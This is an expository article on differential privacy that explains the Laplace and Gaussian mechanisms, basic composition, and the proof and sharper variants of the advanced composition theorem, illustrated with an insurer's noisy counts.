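# The advanced composition theorem and noise calibration for differentially private training

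## Differential privacy, noise and basic composition

The advanced composition theorem applies to algorithms that use the same people's data repeatedly. Over k uses, the parameter ε that bounds the privacy risk grows roughly with the square root of k instead of with k itself, but the guarantee has a small added probability of failure. Training a machine-learning model requires such a theorem because it uses the same records over hundreds or thousands of steps, and a bound that grew in proportion to the number of steps would soon be too weak to be meaningful.

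Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the advanced composition theorem in 2010. It concerns differential privacy, a mathematical definition of when a published result keeps individuals' data private. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proposed the definition in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, under the name ε-indistinguishability.

### The definition

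Suppose a health insurer holds one record for each employee of a firm and publishes the number of employees who have claimed for a certain condition. This is a counting query, and we will use it as an example for most of what follows.

Two datasets are neighbours if one of them consists of the other plus one more person's record. A mechanism is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and returns an output. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

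P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S).

Either neighbour can be x, so the inequality holds in both directions. At ε = 0.1, the presence of one employee's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. The datasets are fixed, and the definition makes no assumption about what the reader of the output already knows. It also allows a study to learn about people in general. In the journal version of their paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, a known smoker. A differentially private study may teach her insurer that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the insurer may then judge Alice more likely to have it. But the insurer would have reached that conclusion whether or not Alice's record was in the study.

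The 2006 paper defined two datasets of the same fixed size as close if they differed in one entry, so that one person's record replaced another's. The journal version instead used the addition or removal of one record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a mechanism that is ε-differentially private for addition and removal is 2ε-differentially private for replacement. Values of ε from papers with different conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

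Useful values of ε cannot be arbitrarily small. Removing people one at a time from a dataset of size n empties it in n steps, and each step changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is far below 1/n, the output distribution is almost the same as it would be with no data.

### Sensitivity and Laplace noise

The amount of noise needed depends on how much one person's data can change the result. The sensitivity Δ of a function f is the largest difference between f(x) and f(x′) over all pairs of neighbouring datasets x and x′. For a count, Δ = 1.

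The Laplace mechanism publishes f(x) plus a random number from the Laplace distribution of scale λ, whose density at y is proportional to exp(−|y|/λ) and whose standard deviation is √2·λ. The right scale is λ = Δ/ε, and the proof takes one line. At any output t, the ratio of the two densities is

exp((|t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)|)/λ) ≤ exp(|f(x) − f(x′)|/λ) ≤ exp(Δ/λ) = e^ε,

where the first step is the triangle inequality.

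For the insurer's count at ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and the noise exceeds 6 in either direction about 5% of the time. The noise does not depend on the size of the firm. An error of 6 matters little for a count of 417 and is negligible for a count of 400,000, but it makes a count of 3 useless.

Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. If M is ε-differentially private and g is any function, deterministic or random, that does not use the data again, then g(M(x)) is also ε-differentially private. For a deterministic g, this holds because g(M(x)) lies in a set S exactly when M(x) lies in the set of values that g maps into S, and the definition already covers every set. The insurer can therefore round a noisy count to a whole number or replace a negative one with zero without weakening the guarantee. Nor can an analyst who holds only the output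 weaken it by computing with that output.

### Allowing a small failure probability

The pure definition is strict about rare events. A single output that is possible under x and impossible under x′ violates it for every finite ε, however unlikely that output is. The usual relaxation, which Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, in *Our Data, Ourselves*, introduced in 2006, adds a second parameter. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

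P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

for all neighbours and all S. With δ = 0 this is the pure definition again.

The parameter δ has to be very small, and an algorithm that Smith (2025) calls "name and shame" in *Lecture 10* shows why. It publishes each person's raw record with probability δ and otherwise keeps it secret. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet it exposes nδ out of n people on average, so δ should be much smaller than 1/n. Steinke (2022) suggests a δ of at most 10⁻⁶ with an ε of around 1 in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*.

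With δ above zero, Gaussian noise becomes usable. The Gaussian mechanism publishes f(x) plus a normal random number of mean zero and standard deviation σ. By the classical rule, for ε and δ between 0 and 1, it is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε,

which for sensitivity 1 is √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, trace the rule's history. The 2006 paper had 2 where the formula now has 1.25, and the smaller constant comes from the 2014 monograph by Dwork and Aaron Roth. They also found about a dozen papers that had applied one version or the other at values of ε and δ where the noise does not deliver the promised guarantee. The restriction on ε is easy to overlook, since the formula returns a plausible number for any ε at all.

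For a single count, the Gaussian mechanism is worse than the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the rule gives σ ≈ 10.6, while Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 and no failure probability. Gaussian noise can be better when the output is a vector. Laplace noise must match the sensitivity in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, while Gaussian noise need only match the sensitivity in the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change. If one person can raise each of d counts by 1, the L1 sensitivity is d and the L2 sensitivity is √d. At δ = 10⁻⁶ and equal ε, the Gaussian mechanism then adds less noise per count from d = 15 onwards, and at d = 100 its standard deviation is 53/ε, compared with 141/ε for Laplace. A gradient has far more coordinates than that, and differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard method of private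 training, uses Gaussian noise.

### Privacy loss as a random variable

Both parameters describe a single underlying quantity. Fix two neighbours x and x′, run M on x, and call the output y. The privacy loss is

L(y) = ln( P(M(x) = y) / P(M(x′) = y) ),

with densities in place of probabilities where the output is continuous. It measures the evidence that y gives for x over x′. At zero the output fits both datasets equally well; a large positive value all but proves that the data were x; a negative value points to the wrong dataset. Since y is random, so is L.

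A mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when the privacy loss L never exceeds ε for any pair of neighbours. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, L exceeds ε with probability at most δ, so we can prove an (ε, δ) guarantee by bounding the upper tail of L.

Suppose the insurer adds Laplace noise to its count, and x is the dataset with one more claimant. Half the time the noise is positive, so the output lies above both true counts and the loss is exactly ε, the maximum allowed. Otherwise the loss is smaller and can be as low as −ε.

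Gaussian noise behaves differently. Let the true values be μ on x and μ′ on x′. The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities at y is

((y − μ′)² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ²) = (μ − μ′)(2y − μ − μ′)/(2σ²).

The squares of y cancel and leave a linear function of y. Since y is normal with mean μ and variance σ², L is normal too. Its mean is (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²), which follows from putting y = μ, and its variance is the square of the slope times σ², which comes to (μ − μ′)²/σ². In the worst case μ and μ′ differ by the full sensitivity Δ, and then

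L ~ N(ρ, 2ρ), with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

The variance is twice the mean, so the mean alone determines the distribution. The same holds for vectors, with Δ as the L2 sensitivity.

The Gaussian mechanism's privacy loss is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so the mechanism is not purely private for any finite ε. Large losses are rare, though. With σ = 10.6 and Δ = 1, the loss has a mean of about 0.0045 and a standard deviation of about 0.094. A loss above 0.5 is more than five standard deviations from the mean and has a probability below 10⁻⁷, compared with the classical rule's bound of 10⁻⁶.

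Some of that slack comes from bounding the normal tail by a simple formula, and some from the tail condition itself, which is sufficient for (ε, δ)-differential privacy but not necessary. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, removed both. They showed that Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε·Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

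where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. No formula solves this for σ, but a computer finds the answer by binary search. For the count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ it is σ ≈ 8.1, which cuts the variance of the classical rule by about 40%.

The same condition shows how the classical rule fails outside its range. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the rule gives σ ≈ 0.53, which makes the left-hand side about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly twice the requested δ. A larger constant cannot fix the rule for every ε. Balle and Wang prove that the noise must stay above Δ/√(2ε) as ε grows, and any constant multiple of 1/ε eventually drops below that bound.

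### Why guarantees must be added up

*Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes what can go wrong when the insurer publishes a second number. An employer may ask its health insurer how many employees have claimed for condition X. Yesterday the exact answer was 416. Today, after one new person has joined the firm, it is 417, and the employer knows that the newcomer has the condition. The employer would have learned almost nothing about anyone from either number alone.

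This is a differencing attack, and the obvious defences against it are weak. Requiring every question to cover a large group does not help, because both counts already cover large groups. The insurer could instead log the questions and refuse any that would complete an attack. But Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that a refusal can itself reveal information, and that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that recognises a dangerous pair of questions.

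If the insurer published 420 yesterday and 415 today, the noise hides a change of one in the true count. But noise of a fixed size protects only a limited number of answers. If the insurer adds fresh Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 to each answer and the employer asks the same question 100 times in one day, the average of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.28. The employer can then easily distinguish a true count of 417 from 416.

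The insurer could prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it, but questions that are different enough from one another can cause the same leak. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had earlier shown that an attacker who asks for enough counts over random subsets of people can reconstruct nearly the whole database unless the noise is large. Steinke and Ullman's rule of thumb is that an attack is probably possible once the number of published values far exceeds the number of people. Each answer therefore needs more noise as the number of answers grows, and the practical question is how much more.

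### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In adaptive composition, several mechanisms run in turn on the same people's data, and each may depend on the outputs before it. Analysts often work this way because they rarely fix all their questions in advance. One who sees an unexpectedly high count may ask for the same count by department, and which departments look interesting will depend partly on the noise in the first answer. Gradient descent is also adaptive, because each step computes a gradient at the current parameters, which depend on all the earlier gradients.

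Adaptivity breaks weaker definitions of privacy. Steinke and Ullman construct an example for definitions that assume random data and require protection only on average. Each person holds one secret bit, and the bits are uniformly random. One algorithm publishes a noisy copy of all the bits, each only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A second takes a user's guess at the bits and returns the entire dataset if the guess correlates even slightly with the truth, and nothing otherwise. The second algorithm counts as private under the average-case definition because nobody is likely to hit on such a guess when the data are random. But the first algorithm's output is such a guess, so an analyst who runs the two in turn recovers everyone's data almost every time.

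The second algorithm is not differentially private, because the definition's inequality must hold for every dataset, including those that match the guess. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds when earlier outputs have revealed something about the data.

### Basic composition

Under the simplest composition rule, the privacy parameters add. If M₁, …, M_k are mechanisms, possibly adaptive, and M_j is ε_j-differentially private for any earlier outputs, then publishing all k outputs is (ε₁ + … + ε_k)-differentially private.

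To prove it, take neighbours x and x′ and a sequence of outputs y₁, …, y_k. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probability of each output given the ones before it, and so

P(y₁, …, y_k | x) / P(y₁, …, y_k | x′) = ∏ⱼ P(M_j(x) = y_j | y₁, …, y_{j−1}) / P(M_j(x′) = y_j | y₁, …, y_{j−1}).

In the j-th factor, the earlier outputs are the same in the numerator and denominator. Any procedure the analyst uses to choose the next mechanism from those outputs therefore chooses the same one in both, and that mechanism is ε_j-differentially private. Each factor is at most e^(ε_j), so the product is at most e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k). Summing over all the sequences in a set S gives the inequality in the definition, with the same bound whether the mechanisms are chosen adaptively or fixed in advance.

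Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the privacy loss of the whole sequence is the sum of the losses at each step. If the loss at each step j is at most ε_j, the total loss is at most the sum of the ε_j.

For approximate mechanisms both parameters add. Running k mechanisms in turn, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, is (kε, kδ)-differentially private.

The rule lets a data holder treat ε as a budget. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues prove that the analyst may choose the ε for each question along the way, provided that the data holder stops answering before the sum passes the limit. The rule also applies across organisations that don't coordinate. If two hospitals each publish an ε-differentially private study, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε. But a firm's insurer that publishes its count at ε = 0.5 on each of 250 working days ends the year at ε = 125, which allows a factor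 of e^125, too large to give any meaningful protection.

The same rule can be used to choose the noise for a fixed total budget. Suppose an analyst wants k answers, each of sensitivity 1, under a total budget of ε. An even split gives each answer ε/k, so the Laplace mechanism needs noise of scale k/ε, which has a standard deviation of √2·k/ε. At ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 14 if there are ten counts and about 1,400 if there are a thousand. The latter is more than three times the 417 that the insurer was trying to report.

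Some sets of questions don't need more noise as their number grows. If the counts cover separate groups, such as age bands, one person can change only one of them, so the L1 sensitivity of the whole list is 1 and noise of scale 1/ε suffices however many bands there are. But when one person can change every count, Steinke shows that the basic composition rule is exact for pure differential privacy. If a person's record raises all k counts by one, any output in which every noisy answer lies at or above its true value is e^ε times as likely with that person as without, so the mechanism has no better pure guarantee than ε. Such an output requires all k noise terms to be positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k). For a hundred queries that is less than one in 10³⁰, far below any δ that an analyst would choose, but the pure definition still requires enough noise in every answer to cover this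 event.

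## The advanced composition theorem and its proof

When one person's record raises all k counts by one, the total privacy loss reaches kε only if all k Laplace noise terms are positive, which has probability 2^(−k). An (ε, δ) guarantee can exclude an event that rare, so basic composition overestimates the privacy loss once we accept a small failure probability.

To see how pessimistic basic composition is, suppose the insurer publishes its count on 250 working days with fresh Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, and one employee's record raises the true count by one every day. Each day, the privacy loss is +0.1 with probability 0.5, −0.1 with probability 0.452, and between these values otherwise. Over the year, the positive and negative losses largely cancel. The daily loss has a mean of ε − 1 + e^(−ε), or about 0.0048, and a standard deviation of about 0.098, so the total over 250 days has a mean of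 about 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. Basic composition bounds the total at 25, which is 15 standard deviations above the mean.

The running total of the privacy loss is a random walk with a slight upward drift. Each step is about ε in size, so after k steps the walk has spread by about ε√k, and the drift has added about kε²/2. When ε is small, both are far below kε.

Steinke notes that the loss of any ε-differentially private mechanism equals ε with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). To see why, let S be the set of outputs whose loss is exactly ε, and let p be its probability on x. On x′, S has probability e^(−ε)p, so its complement has probability 1 − e^(−ε)p, which is at most e^ε(1 − p) by the definition of differential privacy. Solving for p gives the bound. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.525, so 250 losses all reach their maximum with probability at most 0.525^250, or about 10^(−70).

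### The composition experiment

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan needed a composition theorem for an algorithm in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* that answers a very large set of queries over many rounds. In each round the algorithm samples queries with probabilities that depend on the data, so every draw causes some privacy loss. But they stated the theorem for a much wider setting. Most earlier results covered repeated use of one database, and they wanted the theorem to also protect someone whose data go into many releases over a lifetime, from different databases and through different mechanisms.

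They defined this setting by an experiment with an adversary, meaning any algorithm that tries to learn whether the releases used a certain person's data. The experiment has two versions, numbered b = 0 and b = 1, and the adversary does not know which one is running. Each of the k rounds has two steps:

1. The adversary chooses two neighbouring databases, x_j⁰ and x_j¹, a mechanism M_j from an agreed family, and any parameters that the mechanism takes. The family might be all ε-differentially private mechanisms.
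2. The experimenter runs M_j on the database numbered b and gives the adversary the output y_j.

The adversary can base each choice on everything it has seen so far. Its view, V⁰ or V¹ depending on the version, consists of its own random choices and the k outputs, which together determine all its other choices. The family is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private under k-fold adaptive composition if, for every adversary, V⁰ and V¹ satisfy the usual inequality in both directions.

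Suppose x_j⁰ always contains Bob's record, and x_j¹ is the same database with that record replaced by junk. Version 0 is the real world, and version 1 is a world in which no release depended on Bob's record. If the two views have nearly the same distribution, the adversary can't reliably tell which world it is in.

The two candidate databases in a round only have to be neighbours of each other, and they can be unrelated to the databases in other rounds. The first round's could belong to a hospital and the second's, ten years later, to an employer's insurer. Because the adversary chooses the databases, the experiment also covers cases where one release affects the data behind another, as when a published study changes who enrols in the next one. The design comes from cryptography, where an attacker submits two messages, receives the encryption of one and tries to tell which it was.

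The number of rounds and the privacy parameters are fixed before the experiment starts. Choosing ε based on earlier outputs requires a separate proof.

Dinur, Dwork and Nissim had already proved growth with the square root of k for special cases in papers from 2003 and 2004. They tracked how an adversary's confidence in a guess about one record changes from answer to answer. Their arguments applied to specific mechanisms and required all k uses to be on the same database. Dwork and colleagues extended the arguments to every differentially private mechanism and to the experiment above.

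### The theorem

Let ε > 0, δ ≥ 0 and 0 < δ′ < 1. If each of k mechanisms is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then under k-fold adaptive composition they are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

ε′ = ε·√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The mean term, kε(e^ε − 1), bounds the expected total loss. For small ε, it is about kε², or ε times basic composition's kε.

The square-root term, ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)), covers random variation above the mean. It depends on the failure probability δ′ only through the square root of a logarithm, so reducing δ′ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² makes the term only 1.41 times as large.

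In the total failure probability kδ + δ′, the term kδ covers failures of the k individual mechanisms and is zero for pure mechanisms. The analyst chooses δ′, which is not a parameter of any mechanism, so changing it does not alter the noise. The composition of the same k mechanisms satisfies the guarantee for every δ′, but a smaller δ′ gives a larger ε′.

For the insurer's 250 counts at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the square-root term is 8.3 and the mean term is 2.6, so ε′ is about 10.9, compared with 25 under basic composition. The mean term grows in proportion to k, so the bound eventually grows faster than the square root of k. At these values of ε and δ′, the mean term overtakes the square-root term after about 2,500 uses. Smith (2025) observes in *Advanced Composition* that a total ε′ of at most 1 requires kε² to be below 1, and in that range the square-root term is larger.

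### Reducing the theorem to a tail bound

Suppose first that δ = 0, so that every mechanism is ε-differentially private. Let L be the total privacy loss, which is ln(P(V⁰ = v)/P(V¹ = v)) at a view v drawn from version 0 of the experiment. Roth (2011), in *Composition Theorems*, collects all views whose loss exceeds ε′ into a bad set B. If V⁰ falls in B with probability at most δ′, then for every set S of views

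P(V⁰ ∈ S) ≤ P(V⁰ ∈ B) + P(V⁰ ∈ S outside B) ≤ δ′ + e^(ε′)·P(V¹ ∈ S).

The last step holds because every view outside B is at most e^(ε′) times as likely in version 0 as in version 1. The result is the inequality in the definition, and swapping the two versions gives the other direction. So it is enough to prove that L exceeds ε′ with probability at most δ′.

As in the proof of basic composition, L is a sum L₁ + … + L_k, where L_j is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities of output y_j, given everything before it. The adversary's random choices have the same distribution in both versions, so they cancel.

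### The expected loss of one mechanism

Each L_j lies between −ε and ε. The proof also needs a bound on its mean, and Dwork and colleagues describe this bound as their key technical contribution.

Let P and Q be a mechanism's output distributions on two neighbouring datasets. Steinke gives a short argument that the mean loss must be less than ε. If the mean were ε, the loss would have to equal ε at every output, so P(y) would be e^ε·Q(y) for every y. Summing over all y would then give 1 = e^ε, which is false for any positive ε. Because probabilities add up to one, if some outputs are more likely under P, others must be less likely.

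The full bound takes a few lines. The mean of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) when y comes from P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. Therefore

D(P‖Q) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)

= Σ_y (P(y) − Q(y))·ln(P(y)/Q(y))

≤ ε·Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

≤ ε(e^ε − 1)·Σ_y min(P(y), Q(y))

≤ ε(e^ε − 1).

The equality combines the two divergences, whose logarithms differ only in sign. The next line holds because the logarithm is at most ε in absolute value. The bound after that holds because the larger of P(y) and Q(y) is at most e^ε times the smaller, so their difference is at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller. The final bound holds because the smaller probabilities add up to at most 1.

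The mean is of order ε² because the second line of the calculation multiplies the logarithm by the relative difference between the two probabilities, and both are of order ε. At ε = 0.1, the bound on the mean is 0.0105, about a tenth of the largest possible loss.

### From the mean to the tail

In adaptive composition, the k losses are generally not independent. If they were, a standard inequality for sums of independent bounded variables would finish the proof.

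An adversary can keep a running total of the losses, because it chose both databases and can compute each loss from the output. For example, it might ask for noisy counts at ε = 0.1 while the total is below 2, and once the total reaches 2, ask only questions with a constant answer, whose loss is zero. The later losses then depend heavily on the earlier ones, but given any history, the next loss still lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and has a mean of at most 0.0105. The history determines the adversary's next choice of mechanism and databases, so given the history, L_j is the loss of one particular ε-differentially private mechanism on one particular pair of neighbours. The bounds on the range and mean apply to every such mechanism and pair.

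Let μ_j be the mean of L_j given the history before round j, and let D_j = L_j − μ_j. Whatever that history is, D_j has expected value zero. A running sum of such terms is called a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler may change the stakes after every round based on earlier results, so the rounds need not be independent, but no betting strategy makes the expected gain positive.

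The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds how far a martingale with limited steps can wander. Given the history, each D_j lies in an interval of length 2ε, and for such steps the inequality is

P(D₁ + … + D_k ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2kε²)).

It follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds a single step. If D has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 2ε, then E[e^(λD)] ≤ e^(λ²ε²/2) for every λ. To prove the lemma, note that ln E[e^(λD)] and its first derivative are both zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of D when the probabilities are reweighted in proportion to e^(λD). The reweighted variable still lies in the same interval, so its variance is at most ε², and integrating twice gives the result.

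Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, show how to add up such steps without independence. Given the history before round k, the sum D₁ + … + D_{k−1} is a known number, and Hoeffding's lemma applies to D_k. Averaging over histories gives

E[e^(λ(D₁ + … + D_k))] ≤ e^(λ²ε²/2)·E[e^(λ(D₁ + … + D_{k−1}))].

Repeating this for every earlier round gives a bound of e^(kλ²ε²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum reaches t is then at most e^(kλ²ε²/2 − λt). Setting λ = t/(kε²) minimizes this bound and gives the Azuma–Hoeffding bound.

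The pure case follows by setting t = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)), which makes the bound exactly δ′. The means μ_j add up to at most kε(e^ε − 1), so the total loss L exceeds ε′ with probability at most δ′.

Subtracting each round's mean given its history is necessary. Roth applies Azuma's inequality to the sum of the losses L_j themselves, treating 2ε as the most that one round can change the expected total. This leaves a small gap in the argument, because a round's output can also change the adversary's later choices, and so the means of later rounds. Using the centred differences D_j avoids this problem.

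The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the tail of the total loss for every k, however far out. A normal approximation would not be accurate enough. For independent mechanisms, the central limit theorem makes the total loss approximately normal, with a mean of at most about kε²/2 and a variance of at most kε². Steinke points out that the general error bound for this approximation shrinks only like 1/√k, and the error would be added to δ. Guaranteeing an error of 10⁻⁶ this way would take on the order of 10¹² mechanisms.

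### Mechanisms with a failure probability

The argument fails if δ > 0, because the privacy loss may then be unbounded. Smith gives the example of the "name and shame" algorithm, whose loss is infinite when it publishes the record that differs between the two datasets. Its expected loss is therefore infinite however small δ is. The proof has to separate out these failures before taking expectations.

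A decomposition lemma does this. Suppose P and Q satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality in both directions. Then there are distributions P′, P″, Q′ and Q″ such that

P = (1 − δ)P′ + δP″ and Q = (1 − δ)Q′ + δQ″,

where P′ and Q′ satisfy the pure inequality for ε, again in both directions. The mechanism therefore behaves as if it first tossed a hidden coin. With probability 1 − δ it acts as an ε-differentially private mechanism, and with probability δ it may do anything at all, including publishing the data.

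Steinke proves the lemma by trimming both distributions. Wherever P(y) is more than e^ε·Q(y), he lowers it to e^ε·Q(y). This removes a total probability of P(S) − e^ε·Q(S), where S is the set of outputs at which P is lowered, and the (ε, δ) inequality for S limits this to δ. He trims Q against P in the same way. The two amounts removed may differ, but lowering a threshold from e^ε towards 1 continuously increases the amount removed, so suitable thresholds make the amounts equal. Rescaling the trimmed distributions gives P′ and Q′. If the amount removed is less than δ, moving some more of each trimmed distribution into the failure part raises it to δ.

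The two amounts must be equal so that the coin has the same bias on both datasets. Otherwise, the absence of a failure would be evidence about which dataset the mechanism used.

In k rounds there are k hidden coins. Whatever the history, each shows a failure with probability δ, so at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is at most kδ. If none does, every round is pure and the earlier proof applies. Writing "ok" for the event of no failure, we get

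P(V⁰ ∈ S) ≤ (1 − δ)^k·P(V⁰ ∈ S | ok) + kδ

≤ (1 − δ)^k·(e^(ε′)·P(V¹ ∈ S | ok) + δ′) + kδ

≤ e^(ε′)·P(V¹ ∈ S) + δ′ + kδ,

which completes the proof. Dwork and colleagues outlined a slightly different reduction, in which they replaced only one of the two output distributions by a nearby one that satisfies the pure inequality.

### A proof by simulation

Smith proves the theorem in another way, which removes the dependence between rounds altogether. It uses randomised response, an old survey technique for sensitive yes-or-no questions. Each respondent gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise, which is ε-differentially private. Smith adds a leak that occurs with probability δ. This gives two random variables, U and V, one for each possible true answer:

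| Outcome | Probability under U | Probability under V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − δ)·e^ε/(e^ε + 1) | (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) |
| 1 | (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) | (1 − δ)·e^ε/(e^ε + 1) |
| "I am U" | δ | 0 |
| "I am V" | 0 | δ |

Suppose an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism has output distributions P and Q on two neighbouring datasets. Then there is a random function F such that F(U) has distribution P and F(V) has distribution Q. When δ = 0, we find F by solving two linear equations for each output z. On input 0, F must return z with probability (e^ε·P(z) − Q(z))/(e^ε − 1), and on input 1 the same formula applies with P and Q exchanged. These probabilities are never negative because P and Q are within a factor of e^ε of each other.

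A simulator can then reproduce an adaptive sequence of k mechanisms from k independent copies of U or of V, all drawn in advance. In round j it uses the outputs so far to determine which mechanism and databases the adversary would choose, then applies the matching function F to the j-th copy. Only the choice of functions is adaptive, and applying them is post-processing, which cannot weaken the guarantee. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for k independent rounds of leaky randomised response.

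If no leak occurs, each of those rounds has a loss of +ε or −ε, with a mean of ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The Chernoff bound for independent variables gives the same square-root term as before and a smaller mean term. The total loss is a shifted and rescaled binomial variable, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) uses its exact distribution to derive the optimal composition bound.

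### Sharper constants

The original mean term is at least twice as large as it needs to be, because the proof bounds D(P‖Q) by adding D(Q‖P) to it. Dwork and Rothblum showed that half the resulting bound is enough. They replaced P and Q with a pair of distributions whose loss is always −ε, 0 or ε, with the same maximum loss and at least as large a mean. For such a pair the two divergences are equal, so each is at most ε(e^ε − 1)/2.

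They call this bound tight, but that is true only in the limit of small ε. The exact maximum is the mean loss of randomised response, and there is a short proof. If L is the loss when the output comes from P, then e^(−L) is Q(y)/P(y), and its average under P is the sum of all the Q(y), which is 1. The function e^(−ℓ) is convex, so between ℓ = −ε and ℓ = ε it lies below the straight line joining its two endpoints:

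e^(−ℓ) ≤ cosh ε − (ℓ/ε)·sinh ε.

Taking the average of both sides gives 1 ≤ cosh ε − (E[L]/ε)·sinh ε, which rearranges to

E[L] ≤ ε(cosh ε − 1)/sinh ε = ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

A slightly larger bound, ε²/2, is easier to use and comes from concentrated differential privacy. This is a definition that compares the privacy loss with a normal variable. In the version of Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, a mechanism satisfies it with parameter ρ if

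E[e^(tL)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every t ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the value of E[e^(tL)] when L is normal with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, the distribution of the Gaussian mechanism's loss. The advanced composition theorem for pure mechanisms then follows in three steps:

1. Every ε-differentially private mechanism satisfies the definition with ρ = ε²/2. By Hoeffding's lemma, E[e^(tL)] ≤ e^(t·E[L] + t²ε²/2) for every t. At t = −1 the left-hand side is 1, which forces E[L] ≤ ε²/2, and putting this back into the lemma gives the claim.
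2. Under composition the values of ρ add up, by the same round-by-round argument as for the martingale. The total for k mechanisms is kε²/2.
3. By Markov's inequality, a mechanism with parameter ρ is (ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ′)), δ′)-differentially private for every δ′.

With ρ = kε²/2, this gives

ε′ = ε·√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε²/2.

The table gives ε′ for the insurer's 250 counts at δ′ = 10⁻⁶ with each version of the mean term.

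| Version | Mean term | ε′ at ε = 0.1 | ε′ at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues, 2010 | kε(e^ε − 1) | 10.9 | 122.6 |
| Dwork and Rothblum | kε(e^ε − 1)/2 | 9.6 | 82.1 |
| Bun and Steinke | kε²/2 | 9.6 | 72.8 |
| Smith | kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | 9.6 | 72.2 |

At ε = 0.1 the three later versions agree to one decimal place, and the original is only 14% higher, because the square-root term, which they all share, makes up most of the total. At ε = 0.5 the mean term matters much more. Dwork and Rothblum wrote that halving it improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy by a factor of √2 in any application of the theorem, but the gain comes close to that only where the mean term dominates. Published calculations use all of these versions, so two correct applications of "advanced composition" to the same mechanisms can give different values of ε′.

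### Unequal privacy parameters

The proof does not need every mechanism to have the same ε. If mechanism j is (ε_j, δ_j)-differentially private, its centred loss lies in an interval of length 2ε_j, and the sum of the squares ε_j² takes the place of kε² in the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. In the form that Steinke gives, the whole sequence is (ε′, δ₁ + … + δ_k + δ′)-differentially private with

ε′ = ½·Σε_j² + √(2 ln(1/δ′)·Σε_j²).

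The plain sum of the ε_j is also a valid bound with the same total failure probability, so the analyst can use the smaller of the two.

Because advanced composition adds the squares of the ε values, a few weakly protected releases can dominate the total. Suppose the insurer publishes 100 counts at ε = 0.1 and one more at ε = 1. Under basic composition, the extra count adds as much as ten of the others, and the total is 11. In the sum of squares, it adds as much as all 100 others together, which brings the sum to 2. At δ′ = 10⁻⁶, this gives ε′ ≈ 8.4, compared with about 5.8 without the extra count.

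## Advanced composition compared with basic and optimal composition

Advanced composition always gives a valid bound, but for a small number of mechanisms basic composition gives a smaller one. Take k pure mechanisms with ε = 0.1 each, and let the extra failure probability δ′ be 10⁻⁶. Basic composition gives a total of 0.1k and no failure probability. In the 2010 formula, ln(1/δ′) is 13.82, so the two terms are

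0.1·√(2 · 13.82 · k) = 0.526·√k and 0.1·(e^0.1 − 1)·k = 0.0105·k.

At k = 100, the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05, for a total of 6.3, compared with 10 for basic composition. The sharper mean term kε²/2, which is 0.005k here, reduces the total to 5.8.

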